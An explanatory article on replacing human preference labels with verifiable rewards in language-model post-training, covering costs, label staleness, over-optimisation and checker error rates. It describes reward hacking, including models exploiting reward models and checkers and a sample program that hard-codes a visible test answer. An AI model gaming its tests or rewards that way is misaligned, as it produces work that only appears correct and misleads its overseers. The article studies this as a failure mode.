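# Replacing human preference labels with verifiable rewards in post-training, and the effect on how fast models are revised

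## How human preferences and automatic checks each score a model's answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each of a language model's answers, and the result is the score the model learns from. Since late 2024, AI developers have used RLVR widely for mathematics and programming, and increasingly for tasks that involve software tools. On those tasks it has largely displaced reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the score comes from a second neural network trained on people's choices between answers. Programs can check answers faster than people can compare them, so the change might let developers revise their models more often.

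A language model takes the text so far, split into units called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It produces an answer by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web, in a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model has learned a great deal, but it was trained only to continue documents. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining. The researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, traces the term's first prominent public use to OpenAI's release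 of GPT-4 in 2023.

The simplest kind of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and the model trains to reproduce them. For many qualities, though, there is no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model without example answers. The model makes several attempts at a prompt, called rollouts, and each complete rollout usually receives a single number, called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable, so what the model learns depends on how rewards are assigned. In a video game, the rules determine the reward, but no such rules exist for most requests to a chatbot.

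Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, illustrates the difference with two prompts. The first asks the model to explain opportunity cost in economics. A decent reply defines it as the value of the next best alternative and mentions the wages a student gives up by studying for an hour. Another reply might be more careful and twice as long. Which is better depends on how a reader weighs clarity against completeness, and no formula can decide that. The second prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. A program can extract the final number from the response, using a convention such as putting it in a box, and compare it with the correct answer, 77. If they match, the program gives a reward of 1 without checking the working.

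### RLHF in three steps

Learning a reward from comparisons is older than chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compared segments of an agent's behaviour and an algorithm fitted a reward to the choices. Ouyang and colleagues, at OpenAI, applied the approach to the language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. Their recipe became the standard one:

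1. Labellers write demonstrations of good answers, and the developers fine-tune the base model on them. The InstructGPT set had about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labellers compare answers the model has produced, and the developers train a reward model to predict their choices. This set had about 33,000 prompts.
3. The developers run reinforcement learning, with the reward model's output as the reward. This used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels attached.

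In the second step, each labeller ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. Each pair, with a record of which answer the labeller preferred, is a preference label.

To turn labels into a score, the reward model relies on an old statistical model of paired comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between two scores:

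$$\Pr(\text{a person prefers } y_w \text{ to } y_l) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the score, and $\Delta$ the gap between the two scores. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any gap into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss:

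$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, $D$ for the set of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over that set, and $\binom{K}{2}$ for the number of pairs in a ranking of $K$ answers. The term inside the average adds about 0.13 to the loss if the reward model scores the preferred answer two points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it two points lower. Training therefore adjusts the weights most in response to pairs the reward model gets wrong.

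The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. A reward of 3 on this scale therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a reward of 1 from the prime-number check means the answer was 77.

The third step trains the language model to maximise

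$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the fine-tuned model from the first step gave it. Averaged over the model's own answers, the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model has moved from the old one. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A high $\beta$ keeps the model close to its starting point and a low one leaves it freer to chase reward.

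The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues explain that without it the language model can drift away from the fine-tuned version and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Getting a high reward this way, without doing what the developers wanted, is reward hacking. (The full InstructGPT objective had one more term, which rewarded the model for still predicting pretraining text well. Without it, scores on some standard benchmarks fell.)

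In the third step, the reward model scores the answers as many times as training requires, so people are not in the inner loop even under RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues say developers can repeat the second and third steps by collecting new comparisons of the current best model's answers, training a new reward model on them, and then training a new language model. Each repetition requires people to label again.

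### The same loop with a check in place of the reward model

RLVR keeps the loop and the penalty and changes one term. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a set of openly documented models from the Allen Institute for AI, describe it as the existing RLHF objective with a verification function where the reward model used to be:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,v(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right], \qquad v(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the check accepts } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

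The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed earlier version of the model, typically the one the run starts from. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey by Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), uses this form, with a reward of 0 or 1. The Tülu 3 team gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer, a value they chose in pilot runs. Multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect on the objective as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so the number only sets how much a correct answer counts relative to drift from the reference model.

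Removing the reward model also removes the need for the human preference labels used to train it. Developers instead need tasks, each consisting of a prompt and a check that scores answers to it. Tülu 3 used about 30,000 tasks. Half were mathematics problems with known answers, taken from two public collections, and half were instructions with constraints that a program can test, such as a length limit.

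A check is also a fixed function, so the comparison with 77 works on every later version of the model exactly as it did on the first, and nobody has to gather new judgements when the model changes. This seems the most solid reason to expect faster revision. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a related reason in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of the reasoning model of that name. The company used no neural reward models on reasoning tasks, partly because they are open to reward hacking in large training runs, and partly because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process.

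Automatic checks give a narrower signal than human preferences, because the function $v$ covers only what somebody can write a test for. Even on those tasks, it gives a muddled correct answer the same reward as a clear one, and a near miss the same reward as nonsense.

For this reason, developers have replaced preferences on some tasks and kept them on others. The Tülu 3 team ran RLVR as the last stage, after a stage of training on preference pairs. They used a reward model to initialise the value network, which estimates how much reward to expect, but models trained on the check plus the reward model's scores did worse than models trained on the check alone. DeepSeek kept reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final reinforcement learning stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking. Lambert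 notes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF.

### Where the method and its name came from

Rewarding a system for being right is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, but applying it to language models took a few years of partial attempts. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a six-billion-parameter model answer questions with known answers, writing out its reasoning first. They discarded every attempt that ended in a wrong answer, fine-tuned the original model on the rest, used the improved model to generate the next batch, and repeated.

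That looks like supervised learning, but the authors showed that it approximates reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward. The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\,\big]$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the reasoning the model wrote, $\hat y_i$ its answer and $y_i$ the correct one. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ, so a wrong attempt contributes nothing, just as if someone had deleted it. On a test of common-sense questions the method scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model thirty times larger. It also had an obvious weakness: a question the model never answers correctly teaches it nothing. Zelikman and colleagues worked around this by showing the model the right answer as a hint and asking for reasoning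 that led there.

Code can also be rewarded automatically, because a computer can run it. According to *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023), a 2022 system called CompCoder rewarded programs that compiled. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) went further by running unit tests, small tests that compare a program's output with the expected output. Its reward was −1.0 for code that failed to compile, −0.6 for code that crashed, −0.3 for code that ran but failed a test, and +1.0 for code that passed every test. *RLTF* (2023) used the type of failure to decide which part of the program to penalise. Lambert judges that the early work either did not scale as far as later systems or improved models at mathematics and code but made them worse in other areas.

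OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), it attributed the model's abilities to large-scale reinforcement learning and reported that accuracy kept rising as it spent more computing power on that training. OpenAI did not describe the reward, but Lambert nonetheless counts o1, with DeepSeek-R1, as the first successful use of this type of training.

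The name "verifiable rewards" came with Tülu 3, two months after o1. Lambert recalls that the team first meant to call the method "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That name would have suited arithmetic, where there is a stored answer, but a coding problem can have many correct programs, and a test can accept any of them without a stored solution, so the team chose "verifiable" instead. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a detailed recipe, along with results for R1-Zero, a version it trained only by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations first. Much of the industry followed. By December 2026, according to Lambert, reinforcement learning on balance used more computing power than pretraining.

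### The parts of a revision cycle

A revision cycle is the time from deciding to change a model to releasing the changed version. Scoring answers is only one piece of it. The work falls into five parts:

1. Obtaining the training signal. Under RLHF this means collecting preference labels and training a reward model. Under RLVR it means finding or writing tasks and making sure their checks work.
2. Training, which includes generating the rollouts as well as updating the weights.
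3. Combining results. Developers often improve different skills in separate runs and then need a single model. Lambert, in *Training Overview*, describes a recipe that became popular in 2026, in which a lab trains a specialist for each domain and then trains one student model to match them all. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 more than ten.
4. Evaluation, for ability and for safety. The Tülu 3 team tuned their recipe on one set of benchmarks and kept a second set out of sight until the end, to see how far they had overfitted to the first. OpenAI put o1 through safety tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour.
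5. The release decision.

Replacing labels with checks directly affects only the time spent on labelling and reward-model training. Suppose these take three weeks of a hypothetical ten-week revision cycle. If the checks take no time, the cycle shrinks to seven weeks and a lab can fit in 43% more revisions a year. If writing and testing the checks takes two weeks, the cycle shrinks to nine weeks and the gain is 11%. A lab that already collects labels for its next model while the current one is training has less waiting to eliminate.

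### Experiments, checkpoints and releases

"Faster" can refer to three rates: how quickly researchers run internal experiments, how often training produces a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights), and how often the public gets a new model.

The first set of RLVR experiments in the Tülu 3 project covered three kinds of task at four values of $\beta$ each, for a total of twelve runs. The final runs lasted between 46 and 65 hours, depending on the size of the model. During these runs, Lambert and colleagues examined a checkpoint every 40 to 100 training steps and picked the one that did best on their development benchmarks. For all three model sizes, that checkpoint came before the last one. The project produced one finished model per size.

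Automatic checks most clearly affect experiments, because a researcher can score a new idea without commissioning labels. The number of checkpoints is a poor measure of progress, since it depends on how often someone chooses to save. *DeepSeek-R1* names three intermediate checkpoints, Dev1 to Dev3, on the way to a single finished model. Release frequency, the number of versions a lab releases in a given period, also depends on evaluating the model and then deciding whether to release it.

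When OpenAI announced o1, it released an earlier version, o1-preview, that scored much lower in mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74.4% of the problems at the first attempt and o1-preview solved 44.6%. OpenAI said it was still working to make o1 as easy to use as its existing models.

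## What a round of human preference labelling takes in time and money

A developer using RLHF usually buys new preference labels from a company that recruits and manages labellers. In a chapter on preference data, Lambert gives the example of a contract worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. He counts this as one of the smaller contracts.

### From contract to trained model

The developer first has to find a vendor. Labellers are in short supply, and vendors favour customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Lambert says some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

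The developer and vendor then agree on written instructions, which set priorities and cover awkward cases. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT, one of the few sets made public, contain pages of guidance on ranking answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training. Developers have to book labellers for mathematics or code weeks ahead. They cannot always postpone if the model is running late, because vendors plan their workforce weeks or months in advance.

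Before the first batch, the developer also needs a current version of its model that labellers can use online, and training and evaluation software that can take in the results. The labelling itself is simple. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open models of that name, describes a procedure in which a labeller writes a prompt, reads answers from two variants of the model, picks one, and rates it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure.

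The developer and vendor spend the first weeks of the contract working out what they want and how to get it, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of these early batches for poor quality. By week four or five, the team hopes the labels will be improving the model. Lambert warns that this often depends on experience. A first-time team may reach the final weeks without a gain, and must still accept comparisons of answers from a model it has little confidence in. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model.

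Once the labels are in, the developer retrains the reward model and runs reinforcement learning against it. This can be quick compared with a labelling contract, which takes weeks. Meta ran between 200 and 400 iterations of reinforcement learning on each Llama 2 chat model. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so its final run took between 18 and 37 hours, not counting failed runs and reward-model training.

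Prices are harder to find than timings, and Lambert calls this kind of data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. He does not say how many comparisons his $500,000 contract buys. Each would cost $5 if it bought 100,000 and $20 if it bought 25,000, before counting the batches that the developer discards.

### Three documented cases

The best public evidence on pace comes from three projects of 2022 and 2023. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers then trained those who passed and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Labellers ranked several answers to each prompt, so about 33,000 prompts yielded between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

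InstructGPT was trained with close to a single round of preference labelling, since most of the comparisons were of answers from supervised fine-tuned models and only some were of answers from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second. Ouyang and colleagues say that the computing and data collection together cost a fraction of what OpenAI had spent on GPT-3.

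Anthropic worked in a much tighter loop. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages of collection:

- About 86,000 comparisons of answers from an early model, split almost evenly between helpfulness and harmlessness.
- About 54,000 comparisons, nearly all on helpfulness, of answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16.
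- About 22,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from models trained by RLHF. Over about five weeks, the team retrained its reward models and chat models roughly once a week and put the new versions in front of the labellers.

The third stage averaged about 4,400 new comparisons a week. At one point, roughly 20 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had produced about 80% of the data.

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last because Meta kept adding labellers and the existing ones got faster. Meta used this data to train five successive versions of the chat model, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, or about one for every three batches. It says all the fine-tuning, including supervised fine-tuning, took several months of work.

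In all three projects, people often disagreed about which answer was better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group that had produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. If two labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate on every pair, 72.6% agreement means that about one label in six is wrong. A second labeller would catch some of these errors, but most comparisons had only one, to save money. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In Meta's evaluations of finished models, agreement on helpfulness was between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

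### Why labels go stale

A reward model learns from the answers that labellers compared. As training changes the language model, it starts to produce kinds of answers that were rare or absent in those comparisons. Meta warns that the reward model's accuracy can then fall quickly, so the company gathered new comparisons with its latest chat models before each new round of tuning. Lambert loosely calls such data "on-policy", meaning that it comes from the current family of models, though not necessarily from the exact version being trained.

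Better models also make the labeller's job harder. As Llama 2 improved, the share of pairs that labellers marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply. At Anthropic, the final reward model predicted the labellers' choices correctly 74% of the time on answers from the early model, 70% on answers picked as the best of several, and 67% on answers from the RLHF models.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how expensive close calls are. When one answer leads by two points, a labeller prefers it 88% of the time, and a majority vote of three labellers is right 96% of the time. When the lead is only 0.2 points, a labeller prefers the better answer 55% of the time, and a vote needs about 300 labellers to be equally reliable. (A reward model can pool evidence from many similar pairs, so a developer would never buy 300 labels for one pair, but the evidence still has to come from somewhere.)

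To test the value of fresh labels, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained one model using 44,000 comparisons from the first stage alone and another, with identical settings, using 44,000 drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Since the number of comparisons was the same, the gain came from which answers people had compared.

Old labels keep some value. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta collected new preferences in every round of post-training but trained each reward model on all the preference data available by then. The problem with age is mainly that the reward model becomes worse at scoring the newest answers. People's tastes may also change, and Lambert lists drift during and after labelling among the ways human preferences violate the simple assumptions behind a single score.

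### How far a reward model can be pushed

Even with fresh labels, a developer can usefully train against a reward model for only a limited time. At first the reward model's score and the true quality of the answers rise together. Once reward hacking begins, the score keeps rising while quality levels off and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Measuring reward model overoptimization with human labellers would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the truth and called it the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million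 and three billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite, with no change to the language model's weights. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed these curves:

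$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at the start, and $b$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

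Larger proxy reward models and more labels both raised the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. In these experiments, the KL penalty only stopped training earlier. A model at a given KL distance from the initial model had about the same gold score with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their settings.

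The obvious weakness is that the gold model stands in for people, but Bai and colleagues at Anthropic saw a similar pattern with human labels. They split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one and scored the result with the other. The two sets of scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. This test probably understates the problem, because two reward models trained on similar data can make the same errors.

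Buying more labels pushes the limit back only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain in true quality:

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence the developer allows. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log M$, letting the model move further from its starting point brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. If $K$ is not the limit, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million raises the gain by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

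The proof assumes that whoever selects the pairs knows nothing about which answers are good. Repeated labelling breaks this assumption, because each round compares answers from a model that earlier labels have improved. That seems a good reason to prefer several small rounds to one large one, and it fits Anthropic's result with equal numbers of labels.

### Was labelling the bottleneck?

Researchers often describe human preference data as slow and expensive to collect, as in the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The Llama 2 figures partly support this. Labelling took months, compared with hours for reinforcement learning. Meta also found that its reward models were still improving with more data when it stopped collecting. A team starting from nothing also has to arrange a vendor, write instructions and work through the early batches before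 it learns anything.

But even when the first labels take a long time to arrive, later updates can be frequent. A developer with a standing arrangement can receive labels every week and train on whatever has arrived. Anthropic did this in 2022, with weekly batches less than a fiftieth the size of Meta's last one. Human labelling therefore allowed a new model every week, at least for a small team and a limited set of skills.

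These weekly models went to crowdworkers and not to the public, so they are evidence of how fast a lab could produce new checkpoints but little evidence of how often it could have released them. Meta's experience suggests that other work also limited how fast models were revised. Meta received labels every week but trained only five RLHF versions. RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems, and Meta changed its method so that later versions also learned from the best answers of all their predecessors. To save money and time, it used reward models to choose between candidate versions and used human evaluators only for the major ones. Red-teaming lasted several months.

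Meta could also tell from the labels whether each new model was better than the previous one. Labellers in each new round chose among answers drawn from both models, so the comparison added no cost. A lab that stops collecting labels needs another way to compare its models.

Together, the three cases suggest that labelling was expensive and slow to set up, and that it limited how much a model could improve in each round. They do not show that labelling was the reason labs didn't revise their models more often.

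### AI feedback and direct preference optimisation

Developers started replacing human labels well before RLVR spread. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model's judgements for harmlessness. In the data Bai and colleagues collected earlier that year, about 44,000 of 162,000 comparisons were for harmlessness, so the same switch would have removed about 27% of the human labels.

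According to the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a project called RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) used Google's PaLM 2 model instead of people to label existing collections of preference data. The same survey lists a public dataset of about one million AI-generated preferences, not far short of what Meta's labellers produced in 14 weeks. AI labels can go stale too, but replacing them requires computing time rather than a contract. However, the labelling model's mistakes and biases pass into the data. Lambert says many new teams skip human data altogether, and nobody outside the leading labs knows what mix of human and AI preferences those labs use.

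Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removed a different step. It trains the language model on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model. Liu and colleagues class it as a one-stage method, in contrast to the two stages of ordinary RLHF. It works because the model that maximises the RLHF objective has a known form, from which one can work backwards to the reward:

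$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and the reward-model loss turns into a loss on the language model itself:

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

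Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. The developer no longer has to train a reward model or generate new answers during training.

DPO still needs preference pairs, preferably recent ones. For Llama 3, Meta trained its reward models on all its preference data but used only the latest batches for DPO. DPO is also still subject to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports experiments on DPO and related methods in which GPT-4 judged the answers. The curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a simple quadratic.

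By 2024, a developer could run preference training without human labellers, without a reward model, or without either. Crediting RLVR with all the time saved since the InstructGPT era would therefore count some of these savings twice. Preference training and RLVR also overlap, because a program can produce preference labels. Lambert explains that a developer can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "respond in all lowercase", the developer can generate one answer with the instruction and one without, confirm with a few lines of code that the first obeys, and record it as preferred.

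## The kinds of automatic check: answers, compilation, tests, proofs and end states

A few lines of code can confirm that an answer is in lowercase. Checking a repaired program or a mathematical proof takes more preparation, and the check is more likely to be wrong.

A check can reward a wrong output, which is a false accept, or fail to reward a correct one, which is a false reject. Published error rates need careful reading because researchers divide by different totals. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers and 20 right ones, and a check accepts 10 of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. The false accept and false reject rates are both 10%, but 10 of the 28 rewarded answers, or 36%, are wrong. On hard tasks, where most attempts fail, even a fairly accurate check can reward many wrong answers.

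### Matching a final answer

For a mathematics problem, the developer stores the correct answer and asks the model to indicate its final answer, usually by putting it in a box. Lambert also mentions other markers, such as the phrase "The answer is:". A program extracts the model's answer, cleans up the formatting and compares it with the stored one. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The program checks only the final answer, so a model that makes two errors that cancel out still earns the full reward.

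The comparison can't rely on an exact text match, because the same number can be written as 1/2 or 0.5. A program can compare the text after removing differences in formatting, convert both answers to decimals, or use algebra software to test whether they are equal. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four widely used checkers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning. The best checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the worst accepted 53.8%. One text-based checker rejected a quarter of the answers converted between fractions and decimals.

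In the default setting of Math-Verify, a popular open-source checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of failures. Adding a full stop to a correct answer could change its reward from 1 to 0.

Xin also found a false accept with an exact threshold. One checker accepted an answer $a$ in place of the correct answer $g$ whenever

$$|a-g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|$$

The checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every one when it was smaller. The margin is exactly 1 for a correct answer of 10,000, so 10,001 passes, but it is just under 1 for a correct answer of 9,999, so 10,000 fails.

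Models use some of these forms more often than others, so Xin's percentages are not error rates for a training run. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on real model answers to problems from four training datasets. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. On general science questions, one checker rejected 53% of correct answers. The paper gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", which a person would treat as equal but a rule might not.

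False rejects became more common as the models got stronger, because stronger models solve problems with more complicated answers. The error rate of a fixed check can therefore change as the model's answers change.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% of which were correct. The audit comes from *TinyV* (2025), which attributes most of these mistaken rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or in the stored answer it was compared with.

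A developer can instead give both answers to a language model and ask whether they are equivalent. This helps when an answer is written in an unusual form, but it can let through more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, Gupta and Joshi report that one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Another model-based checker in the survey accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

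Stronger models do better. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, collected 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about complex answers, such as matrices and piecewise functions. Human labels showed that o3 was right in 94% of them. (These cases were all disagreements, so they do not show how often either one is wrong overall.)

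A common compromise is to check answers with rules first and use a model to recheck only those the rules reject. Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model this way. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 2.3 points higher than with rules alone, but training took 25.7% longer. When they replaced the checking model with one they had fine-tuned to be more accurate, the model being trained learned to exploit it.

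Developers can avoid the comparison problem by using multiple-choice questions, but then a correct answer is weaker evidence that the model can solve the problem. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of mathematics and engineering questions, Qwen3-235B's score fell from 69% to 56%. In one example they analysed, the model had worked backwards from the options.

### Compilation and type checking

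Code gives a developer more to check because a computer can run it. Lambert uses the example of writing a Python function, fib(n), that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The sequence starts with 0 and 1, and every later number is the sum of the previous two.

The cheapest check is whether the program compiles, meaning that the computer can translate it into a form it can run. This catches misspelled keywords and missing brackets. A type checker goes a little further and confirms, for example, that a function declared to return a whole number does return one. Neither needs any tests or a stored solution. Here is a first attempt:

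```python
def fib(n: int) -> int:
    return n
```

Suppose a model is asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and writes one that returns its input unchanged. The function compiles and the types match, so a developer who used only these checks would give it a reward of 1. Neither check tests whether the output is the right Fibonacci number, so any program that compiles and returns a whole number would get the same reward.

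For this reason, developers mostly use compilation as a lower step in a graded reward. On the CodeRL scale, which runs from −1.0 to +1.0, this attempt would get −0.3.

### Unit tests

Lambert's example has three unit tests, which require fib(0) to be 0, fib(1) to be 1 and fib(10) to be 55. The first attempt passes two of them but returns 10 for fib(10), so its reward under all-or-nothing scoring is 0. Some developers give partial credit in proportion to the tests passed, which would make the reward 0.67.

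If the model can see the tests, it can write a program for those three inputs and no others:

```python
def fib(n: int) -> int:
    return 55 if n == 10 else n
```

This program passes every visible test and is still useless. The developer can catch it by keeping some tests hidden. Suppose there are four hidden tests, for n = 2, 7, 20 and 90, each with a time limit of one second. The program returns 2, 7, 20 and 90, all wrong.

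The usual textbook solution, in which the function calls itself to get the previous two numbers, passes the first three hidden tests. For n = 90 it would need about nine quintillion calls, so it runs out of time. A program that builds up the sequence in a loop needs 90 short steps:

```python
def fib(n: int) -> int:
    a, b = 0, 1
    for _ in range(n):
        a, b = b, a + b
    return a
```

The rewards at each stage are:

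| Program | Compiles, types match | Visible tests, all or nothing | Visible tests, partial credit | Hidden tests, all or nothing | Hidden tests, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its input | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Special-cases n = 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Calls itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Loops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Partial credit distinguishes the slow but correct program from the fake one on the hidden tests, but on the visible tests it gives the fake program, which computes nothing, two-thirds of the full reward. Partial credit helps only when passing the easy tests is real progress towards a solution.

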